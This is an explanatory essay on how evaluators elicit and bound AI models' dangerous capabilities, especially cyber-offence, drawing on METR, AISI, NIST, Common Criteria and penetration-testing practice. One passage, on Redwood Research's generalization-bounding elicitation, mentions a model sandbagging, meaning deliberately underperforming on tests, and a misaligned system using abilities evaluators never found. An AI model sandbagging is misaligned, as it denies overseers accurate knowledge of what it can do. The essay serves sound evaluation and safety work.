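# Elicitation Methods for Bounding the Capabilities of AI Models

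## What it means to bound a capability by searching

Capability evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do. Developers and government institutes run them on new models partly to judge how much a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into a company's computer network. Elicitation is the search for the conditions under which a trained model performs best on these tests, such as the tools it gets, the wording of the task, and the amount of work it may do before the test ends.

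A success in that search is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a test network once, it can do that task, whatever later experiments find. If it fails, the evaluators have learnt only that the conditions they tried did not work, and better ones may exist. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, changed the test conditions and raised the score of GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long superseded, from 0.05 to 1.00 on one set of exercises.

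Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, but that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on one because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. The first claim holds only if the success is real and not the result of a scoring flaw. It also applies only to the test task, which is a stand-in for whatever an attacker would want done. The second claim depends on what "upper limit" means, which requires some definitions.

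### Terms, and one inequality

A setup is everything around the model in a test: tools, prompts, number of attempts, budget, any extra training, and the scaffold. The scaffold is the program that runs the model as an agent, passing it tool results and managing its memory and turns. Elicitation is the search for the setup in which the model does best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives much the same definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It adds that the US standards agency NIST calls this "performance optimisation".

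A lower bound on a model's capability is a level of performance the model has reached in some test. An upper bound is a level the model would not exceed in any setup available to a specified attacker. Evaluators describe this attacker, called the threat actor, by skill, time, money and access to the model.

Write f(s) for the score that a model would average on a task under setup s. Let T be the set of setups that the evaluators tried, and A the set that the threat actor could use. If everything in T is also in A, then

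max f(s) over all s in T ≤ max f(s) over all s in A.

The left side is the lower bound. The right side is what the evaluators want to know, and the difference between the two is the elicitation gap. An upper bound is any number at least as large as the right side. Trying more setups can raise the left side but never lower it, and the evaluators can't calculate the remaining gap from these results. When the search stops improving, the left side may have reached the right side, or the evaluators may have run out of ideas.

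*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that elicitation techniques can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

The condition on the inequality does not always hold, because evaluators sometimes have things that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. In that case T reaches outside A, and the best test score may be higher than anything the attacker could get. Only then can anyone argue that the score is an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse by people, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities and that nobody steals the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. They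 did not think that the evaluations of 2024 came close to meeting these requirements.

So an upper bound always applies to a particular threat actor. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state with specialists and money, whose full abilities are secret. A depends as much on access as on skill. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, points out that an attacker who holds the weights can retrain the model. If the weights are safe but the model is widely deployed, METR notes, evaluators still have to account for many users trying prompts and tools. A also grows as people publish better scaffolds and the price of running a model falls, so a bound that was sound for a given actor in January may not be in December.

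The search can also overestimate a capability. Evaluators estimate f(s) from a limited number of runs, so when they pick the highest of many noisy estimates, they tend to pick one that is too high by chance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of this problem, which it calls overfitting. Evaluators usually guard against it by choosing the setup on one group of tasks and reporting the score on another.

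### What can vary in a setup

The main choices are these.

- Tools are programs that the model can call while it works, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. Without them a model has to do in its head what a person would hand to a computer.
- Prompts are the written instructions. Evaluators reword them to encourage planning, to clear up misunderstandings of the task or to reduce refusals.
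- The simplest scaffold is a loop: the model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. More elaborate ones summarise earlier work when it outgrows what the model can read at once, or set several copies of the model to criticise each other.
- Attempts are fresh runs at the same task. METR (2026) counts picking the best of several runs as an elicitation strategy in its own right.
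- The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- Training here means extra training after the developer has finished the model, usually on examples of the task (fine-tuning). It requires the weights, or a service through which the developer lets customers fine-tune.

The best elicitation method depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to a dozen models on seven benchmarks, using larger token budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work and repeated submission of answers. Repeated submission helped on every benchmark where they tested it. Spreading the budget over parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least where the model had to build up work in a persistent environment. They deliberately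 kept the methods simple and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

An agent's score depends on its budget. METR writes the score as a function s(x) of expenditure x, which can be money, tokens or time. Most published results give a single point on that curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if the curve is still rising where the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound, and the failures at that point may be due to too small a budget. If the curve has flattened, more of the same spending will probably not help, though a different scaffold still might.

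Many failures have more mundane causes. METR's list includes a bug that cuts off the end of the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. In a table of results, these all look the same as inability.

### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and time horizons

Much of the published work uses capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), hacking exercises in which a contestant finds a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The agent typically gets a description and some files, analyses them and submits the flag. The tasks come from competitions for people, some for high-school students and some far harder. CTFs are especially useful for elicitation because the flag is either right or wrong. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that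 attackers often have the same advantage, because they generally know when they have broken into a system and so can keep trying until something works.

A CTF tests one or a few skills in isolation, whereas a cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. This result sets a lower bound on the model's capability, but the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

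The same model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and never properly reached the industrial part. A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI was right to be cautious, but the later success is not clear evidence that the first test under-elicited the model, because the model had changed.

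Time horizons put results from many tasks on one scale. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. To measure it, METR pays experts to do the tasks and times them, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a logistic curve (S-shaped, here falling from 1 towards 0) to the agent's success rate against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

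The number measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that a model succeeds half the time on each task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved roughly a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

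A time horizon also depends on the setup used to measure it. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each. AISI keeps this token cap and a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that both understate what the models can do. When a model solves nearly every task, the suite can establish little more than a lower bound on its horizon. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every run, even under the cap, which leaves hardly any failures from which to estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR regards its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

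### Counting attempts

Since an attacker may try more than once, evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Suppose that the evaluators run a task n times and that c of the runs succeed. Draw k of the n runs at random, without putting any back. The chance that all k are failures is the number of ways to choose k runs from the n − c failures, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Hence

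pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a whole benchmark, one averages this over the tasks.

If 2 of 12 runs succeed (12 is the default in Wei and colleagues' experiments), pass@1 is 1 − 10/12, or 17%. Pass@5 is 1 − C(10, 5)/C(12, 5) = 1 − 252/792, or 68%. The model therefore looks rather dangerous by pass@5, even though it looks poor at the same task by pass@1.

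Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p, which gives 60% here, produces estimates that are too low on average. The function flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

The formula doesn't help when every run fails. With c = 0 it returns zero for every k up to n, yet a model with a 10% chance of success on each run will fail twelve times in a row 28% of the time. An attacker with fifty independent attempts at that task would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The evidence is therefore lopsided even within a single setup, where the tools and prompt stay the same.

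The reasonable size of k depends on the target. Someone attacking a file on their own computer can retry as often as they like. Wei and colleagues contrast this with a login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses, where the attacker may get only one attempt and pass@1 is the relevant measure.

### Attackers, and the model itself

So far, the setups in A have been ones a person could build. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, and that description of A fits only one of them.

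Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A red team plays the adversary, and the bound is good if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are more numerous and probably more skilled, and they can read the same published research. The comparison depends on labour and skill, which evaluators can investigate.

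Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns what the model might do unprompted, when something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. This can happen without an attacker, so comparing the red team with an attacker does not bound this risk. The model might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in the test. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no human evaluator had found. For misuse, they accept that only the capabilities people can elicit matter, so their denial of upper bounds is much less sweeping than it first sounds.

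The published cases, most of them from cybersecurity, mainly concern human-bounding elicitation.

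## How penetration testing and security certification bound an attacker

Computer security specialists were trying to bound what human attackers could do decades before anyone tested an AI model for hacking ability. In a penetration test, a team attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. A successful attack shows that the system has a flaw, but a failed one doesn't show that it is secure, because a better team might have succeeded. AI evaluators have much the same problem when a model fails a test.

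### The flaw hypothesis method

In the 1970s, Clark Weissman and Richard Linde developed the flaw hypothesis method, an early and influential way of organising this search. They did so at System Development Corporation, an American software company that tested its clients' machines. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, divides the method into four stages: generating hypotheses about flaws, confirming or rejecting them, generalising from those confirmed, and recommending repairs.

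The testers work from a written plan that names the system under test, the kind of attacker they are simulating and the point at which the test ends. For highly secure systems, Weissman treats an authorised user who exceeds his permissions as the worst case. The developer also has to keep the system unchanged during the test, or the evidence will apply to a version that no longer exists.

The testers generate hypotheses by studying the design documents and then meeting to brainstorm attacks. Weissman lists ten productive sources of ideas, including flaws in similar systems, unclear parts of the design, and interfaces between components that nobody in particular was responsible for. The team records each suspected flaw on its own sheet and ranks the sheets by how likely the flaw is, how much damage it would do, and how much work it would take to check. They usually study only the flaws ranked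 high or medium, so even a thorough test leaves low-ranked ones unexamined.

Testers do most of the checking by reading code and documentation, because live tests take a lot of resources. A tester gets through 10 to 20 sheets a month. When a hypothesis turns out to be right, the team develops new ones by asking why the flaw exists and where else the same cause might have produced flaws. In a test of IBM's OS/VS2 operating system, the testers traced a simple coding error to a shared piece of code, which had copied the error into several other places.

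Weissman wanted testers to look for flaws rather than a planted prize. In the early 1980s, an agency gave a team a week to reach a dummy file on a system the agency considered well protected. Within an hour the team had effective control of the operating system, and the agency stopped the test. Weissman nevertheless thought this kind of exercise wasteful, because testers with a target spend their time perfecting one break-in when they could be finding more flaws. A capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise also rewards the break-in, which is enough to set a lower bound on what an AI model can do but is little evidence of how many other routes the model could have found.

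According to Weissman, a penetration test can put a reasonable bound on an attacker by showing roughly how much knowledge and experience a break-in would take, but no test can show that a system is flawless. The testing team's talent and diligence limit how good that bound is.

NIST published a more general guide, Special Publication 800-115, in September 2008. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) introduced it to organisations that wanted to assess their own security. NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the management agree the rules and goals in writing, before any testing begins. During discovery, the testers gather information about the system and compare it with known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase they try to exploit what they have found, and each success tends to send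 them back to discovery, because they can now see parts of the system that were invisible from outside. Reporting runs alongside the other phases.

Each successful attack lets testers discover more of the system, so an early failure can leave much of it unexamined. A team that never gets past the first machine learns nothing about the defences behind it, just as AISI learnt little about Mythos Preview's skill with industrial controls when the model got stuck in the office network.

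### Scoring an attack

Weissman left the bound on the attacker in words. The Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories test security products and governments recognise each other's certificates, turns it into a number called the attack potential. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has evaluators add up points for five factors:

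- Elapsed time covers everything from noticing that a weakness might exist to carrying out the attack.
- Expertise is general knowledge of the type of product and of attack methods.
- Knowledge of the target means information about this particular product, from what is on the internet up to secrets that a few of the developer's staff share.
- The window of opportunity is how long the attacker needs access to the product, or how many copies of it.
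- Equipment ranges from free downloads to purpose-built instruments.

The last column of the table scores a hypothetical attack on an electronic lock for gym lockers. The attacker knows such locks reasonably well and works for three weeks, using public documentation, a measuring instrument that they have to order specially, and about a week of access to a lock.

| Factor | Points | Locker attack |
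|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy (under a day) 1; moderate (under a month) 4; difficult (a month or more) 10; none: the attack is impossible | 4 |
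| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 | 4 |

These points are from the 2022 edition, which Common Criteria publishes with errata that evaluators must apply. ISO (2026) has since issued a new edition of its parallel standard, ISO/IEC 18045. In the final draft (ISO, 2025), the annex on vulnerability assessment is binding, whereas in the 2022 edition it is guidance.

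The locker attack scores 15. The evaluators look up that total in a second table to find what level of attacker could carry out the attack. The table also gives the strongest attacker the product can resist, provided that no attack with a lower score works.

| Points for the cheapest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Product resists attackers up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | No rated level |
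| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

At 15 points, an attacker with Moderate potential can open the locker. A laboratory could still certify that the lock resists attackers up to Enhanced-Basic potential. The certificate would be accurate even though the laboratory knows a way to open the lock, because it covers only attackers up to that level. Even a certificate at the top level means only that an attack would need more than High potential.

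If someone turns the attack into a phone app that opens the lock in a few minutes, the scores for elapsed time, expertise and equipment all fall to 0, while the window of opportunity becomes easy and scores 1. The total is 1, so the lock no longer resists even the weakest rated attacker. Common Criteria notes that freely distributed attack tools can let people use equipment without the matching expertise. An AI model that can do an expert's work would presumably lower several of these scores at once. If so, some existing ratings are already too generous.

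A worked example in Common Criteria shows how evaluators estimate how long an attack would take. Users of a terminal choose a pass number of four to six digits, all different, and may not choose a consecutive run such as 7654. In the worst case the number has four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. A lockout limits the attacker to five guesses every five minutes. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. This scores 1 point for time, and easy access to the terminal scores 1 for opportunity. The document gives the total as 1, below Basic, but the points in its tables add up to 2, which is in the Basic band.

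### Where the upper bound comes from

The evaluators' score has the same weakness as the best score in an AI test. Write v(a) for the points of an attack a. Let F be the successful attacks that the evaluators found and E all the successful attacks that exist. Since F is part of E,

min v(a) over all a in F ≥ min v(a) over all a in E.

The left side is the resistance the evaluators measured, and the right side is the product's actual resistance. Further searching can lower the left side but never raise it. If the evaluators find no successful attack, F is empty, and the claim depends entirely on how well they searched.

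Common Criteria requires a more demanding search for vulnerabilities when a product claims to resist stronger attackers. For the two lowest of its five levels of vulnerability analysis, which both claim resistance to Basic attackers, it expects evaluators to know the flaws reported in security mailing lists and bulletins. From the third level upwards, they must also search conference proceedings and university theses. At the top two levels, which claim resistance to Moderate and High attackers, they examine the design evidence systematically, using a method they set out in advance. The evaluators stand in for the attacker, as Redwood Research's 100 contractors stand in for lone terrorists. Matching the search to the threat actor is just as necessary in AI tests.

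A certificate therefore contains almost no information about attackers well above its level. Sweden's certification body explains in FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* that evaluators at the second level do not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. They report leftover vulnerabilities only from the next band up, Enhanced-Basic, because they would typically not recognise the harder ones. An empty list of known weaknesses is therefore weaker evidence of security at the second level than at the fifth.

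The numbers are a convention, so the step from 13 points to 14 has no special significance, although it can decide whether a product passes. Common Criteria warns that the numbers are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), from the industry body GlobalPlatform, notes that smartcard evaluators use different tables and values. CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, mentions a standards project on applying attack potential to deep learning, the technology behind current AI models.

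Evaluators also estimate many of the inputs, since Common Criteria does not always require them to carry out the whole attack. A product with several weaknesses, each hard to exploit, may be easier to break than any individual score suggests, because exploiting one can give an attacker access to another. Evaluators who score each weakness separately will miss this.

I would have more confidence in the ranking of two attacks than in either total.

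### What limits a test

Time is usually the first constraint. Weissman lists five ways to end a penetration test, including stopping after a set number of flaws or a set number of hours, and observes that most tests end when the money runs out. He thinks four people working for six months is about the best size, because the work is exhausting and productivity falls after that. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes EN 17640, a European standard that makes the time limit explicit by estimating the work for each task and defining the skill levels evaluators need.

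When testers have a fixed amount of time, the number of flaws they find is hard to interpret. One group of specialists expected a later release of OS/VS2 to be difficult to break, but according to Weissman, another team using the flaw hypothesis method found more than 20 flaws in under 10 hours of work. They then confirmed about one more per person per hour, and stopped only because their time ran out. Their total reflected the hours available, much as an AI agent's score can reflect its token budget.

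An evaluation's scope can exclude whole classes of attack. Common Criteria excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from vulnerability analysis, and evaluators check only that the developer has implemented the algorithm correctly. A product could therefore pass at the highest level and still be broken by someone who finds a weakness in the algorithm itself. This may be a sensible division of labour, but anyone who uses the certificate to bound attackers in general needs to know about the exclusion.

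The testers' skills and tools matter as much as their hours. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of the same small web application, which had seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective. The developers read code individually rather than attacking a live system as a team, so the result may exaggerate what a good penetration team would miss. It still suggests that a clean report from a single reviewer is weak evidence that a system is secure.

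More reviewers should help, though how much depends on how different they are. If ten reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of spotting a particular flaw, they would all miss it only about 2% of the time. But if they shared the same training and tools, they might all overlook it for the same reason. Weissman notes that the owners of some systems employ several independent teams to get different perspectives.

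Tools differ in what they find, too. In *One Technique is Not Enough* (2011), Austin and Williams compared four techniques on two electronic health record systems: planned manual penetration testing, exploratory manual penetration testing, automated penetration testing, and static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. No technique found every type of vulnerability, and they found almost no individual vulnerability with more than one technique. Planned manual testing found the most design flaws, while static analysis found the most coding errors. Two systems are a small sample, but with so little overlap, even a long search with one tool doesn't show what an attacker could find with another.

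A failed search is more informative when the testers record what they tried, because otherwise an outsider can't distinguish a part of the system that withstood attack from one that nobody tested. *Michigan terminal system* describes students with no formal experience of penetration testing who applied the flaw hypothesis method to an operating system. They wrote up every suspected flaw, including those they failed to confirm, to record which areas they had checked.

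### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Fuzzing is one kind of search for which statistics can estimate how much remains to be found. A program called a fuzzer automatically feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software and checks for crashes. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), Marcel Böhme proposed treating fuzzing the way ecologists treat a wildlife survey. If many of the species in an insect trap are represented by a single specimen, the ecologist has probably missed many others.

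To apply this to software, group the inputs by the route they take through the program, and treat each route as a species. After n inputs, let f₁ be the number of routes that exactly one input has taken. The Good–Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next input takes a new route at

f₁ / n.

If the inputs are independent, each of the n was equally likely to have come last. The last input would have found a new route only if no other input had taken that route, which is true of f₁ of them. So if, after a million inputs, 20 routes have each been taken by only one input, the chance that the next input finds a new route is about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000.

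The ratio f₁/n is also an estimated upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal a bug. This holds if nothing has crashed yet and a first crash would always count as a new route, because the next input then can't be more likely to cause a crash than to take a new route.

The estimate assumes that the fuzzer draws every input independently from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers, known as greybox fuzzers, violate this assumption. They keep the inputs that reached new code and generate further inputs from them, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that this effect, called adaptive bias, makes estimators designed for simpler fuzzers substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might need a run orders of magnitude longer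 to reach the level of safety they indicated. The paper proposed new estimators to address the bias.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to that fuzzer. Suppose a bug appears only when a file carries a valid digital signature, and the fuzzer never produces one. The bug then has zero probability under the fuzzer's distribution, so f₁/n can approach zero even though anyone who can sign a file can still trigger the bug. The fuzzer would also miss a flaw that causes no crash, such as a page that shows one customer's records to another.

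Repeated runs of an AI agent have the same limitation. If twelve independent runs under one setup all fail, evaluators can put the success rate below about 22% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce twelve straight failures less than 5% of the time. With a thousand failures, the bound drops to about 0.3%. Neither bound applies to the same model with different tools, so using a failed search to set an upper limit on what the model can do requires an argument about the setups that nobody ran.

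## Published procedures for eliciting a model's best performance

Outsiders can judge a failed search for a capability more easily if the evaluators followed a written procedure, because they can check what the evaluators tried and how they dealt with failures. METR published the first detailed such procedure in March 2024, and governments have since issued their own guidance.

### METR's guidelines

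METR designed its guidelines for tests of autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks on its own, but expected them to work for other capabilities too. The evaluators improve the setup on a development set of tasks, then measure the score on a separate test set that they have held back.

The procedures begin with basic elicitation, which includes fine-tuning the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses tools and behaves sensibly as an agent. The scaffold should be the best available, and should at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line, and manage tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluators use the one that performs best. A new model that follows instructions noticeably worse than its predecessors probably needs more basic elicitation.

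The evaluators then run the model on the development set, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three types.

| Type of failure | How to recognise it | Example | What happens if it appears in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it and works on nearly every task | The model explains how someone could do the task, without doing it | The evaluators fix it, or count the run as a success |
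| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | The failure stands |
| Tradeoff | It has an easy fix on this task, but the fix may hurt on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it uses up its token budget | The evaluators either treat it as spurious, or fix what they can on the development set and let later failures stand |

All bugs count as spurious, including a missing file or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. Bad habits are harder to classify. METR suggests that a habit is spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if the errors mostly go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are may need only a reminder, whereas one that errs in both directions may have poor judgement.

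After working on the failures, the evaluators rerun the development set and repeat the process. They can stop when they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they can also stop after tackling the five most important causes of failure. They run the test set only after they have stopped making fixes.

How evaluators classify the remaining failures can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model solves 14 of 40 test tasks, and the evaluators judge 6 of the failures spurious, 5 tradeoffs and 15 real. The raw score is 35%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 50%, and also counting the tradeoffs raises it to 62.5%.

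A score that counts failed runs as successes estimates what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work. METR wanted evaluators to obtain this estimate without doing all of that work. The score is not a lower bound, because nobody has seen the model reach it. METR acknowledges that it will be too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. It will be too low if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure. Fixing the problem and rerunning the task is safer than awarding a success, since the model might have failed later in the task for another reason.

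When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with this procedure and had no experimental evidence that the three types of failure are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, though reading and correcting failed runs is laborious.

### Checking the evaluators

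A developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so METR included checks on the evaluators' discretion. The evaluators write an explanation for every failed test run, and a third party can verify the explanations against the transcripts. If the score falls after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming.

Another warning sign is a score that varies widely between runs of the same task. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, for example, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the agent sometimes crashes. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and occasional successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are familiar.

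At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, but they don't have to show that none exists. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. The declaration is therefore weaker than an upper bound on what an attacker could do.

The evaluators also declare that any safety margin they have added for future improvements is large enough. METR's own experiments on the size of such gains date from the GPT-4 period, and METR offered them only as a basis for very rough estimates. The tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the effect of elicitation. But METR also thought that people with access to a model's weights could probably improve its performance much more. METR suggests testing the declarations afterwards by having another team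 try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve.

### AISI's experiments

AISI's teams were using inconsistent methods, and what worked for one model or task often failed on another, so they had trouble building on each other's results. In 2025 AISI published a protocol that treats each attempt at elicitation as a scientific experiment.

Researchers first measure a baseline score using a setup they already understand, so that they can tell how much a new technique adds. They decide how they will analyse the results, and they run a pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before they spend the main budget. They also guard against data leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the material used to develop the setup.

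AISI asks its researchers to report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. These negative results also help bound a capability, for the same reason as Weissman's flaw sheets. Without them, a reader of the final score can't tell how many alternatives the winning setup beat.

The protocol also connects the choice of techniques to the threat actor. AISI considers how attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, the computing power available to them, and their knowledge of the subject, which helps them write good prompts and recognise wrong answers. A result that depends on many copies of a model working together is weak evidence of what an amateur with a cheap subscription could do, at least until someone publishes the software for running them that way. Common Criteria assigns points to similar resources, but AISI describes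 them only in words.

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats advice on the more creative parts as provisional. It recommends that researchers fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. Whether they have tried them all is a matter of judgement, and two competent teams could easily disagree.

### NIST and the International Network

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automatically scored benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate models and agents at developers, companies that deploy AI or outside testing organisations. NIST took comments until 31 March.

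In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University list the four principles that NIST proposed for designing a test: comparability between models, external validity (how well results carry over to real use), cost control, and performance optimisation (elicitation). These principles can conflict. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers internet access an especially consequential choice, because a model may find a benchmark's answers online. Turning off internet access prevents this, but also removes a tool that almost every attacker has.

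The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. They point out that one agent may always fail on the same tasks while another with the same average score fails on different tasks each time. They were thinking of businesses that need dependable software, but the difference also matters for attackers. An attacker who can retry gains little from more attempts with the first agent and a great deal with the second.

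The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its own best practices in July 2026, building on NIST's draft and adding more detail on elicitation for third-party evaluators. Evaluators can revise prompts by hand or have a language model do it, and they record what they changed in each revision, why, and what effect it had. They also record the settings they discarded.

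Companies that host the same model may run it at different numerical precision or with different limits on how much text it can read. These differences are easy to overlook and can make the model look less capable than it is. The Network therefore advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. They should also report how much reasoning the model could do before answering, how many attempts it had, and whether its safeguards were on.

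The Network does not assume that elicitation always aims at an upper bound. For example, someone who wants to know how a customer-service model performs in ordinary use should elicit that level of performance, not the best a determined expert could get.

The Network's advice doesn't cover tests of agents, which include most of the cybersecurity work. It thinks many of its practices still apply to these tests, but refers evaluators to NIST and METR for the extra problems the tests raise. It also leaves out studies of human uplift, which measure how much AI improves what people can do. On 24 November, NIST opened a draft on that subject for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

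### Overfitting to the test

Picking the best of many noisy scores can exaggerate a capability considerably. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on 25 tasks, and the model would in truth solve half of all such tasks with any of the prompts. Chance gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score nearly 70% on average. On new tasks it would go back to 50%.

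The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards choosing a setup on the same tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of tasks:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings
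- an evaluation set with the other 20–30%, which evaluators use only for the final score.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks in a set matters more than its share of the total. Splitting a small suite makes the final score imprecise. If 10 of 40 tasks are in the evaluation set and the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Running each task several times averages out the model's randomness, but the score still depends on which 10 tasks the evaluators held back.

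The Network's rules require evaluators to finish tuning before they use the evaluation set, whereas METR's procedure lets them correct spurious failures that first appear in the final test. This is reasonable if the correction would work on nearly any task, as fixing a crashed tool would. METR also lets evaluators patch tradeoffs at that stage, which is harder to defend because, by definition, such a patch may work only on the task being tested.

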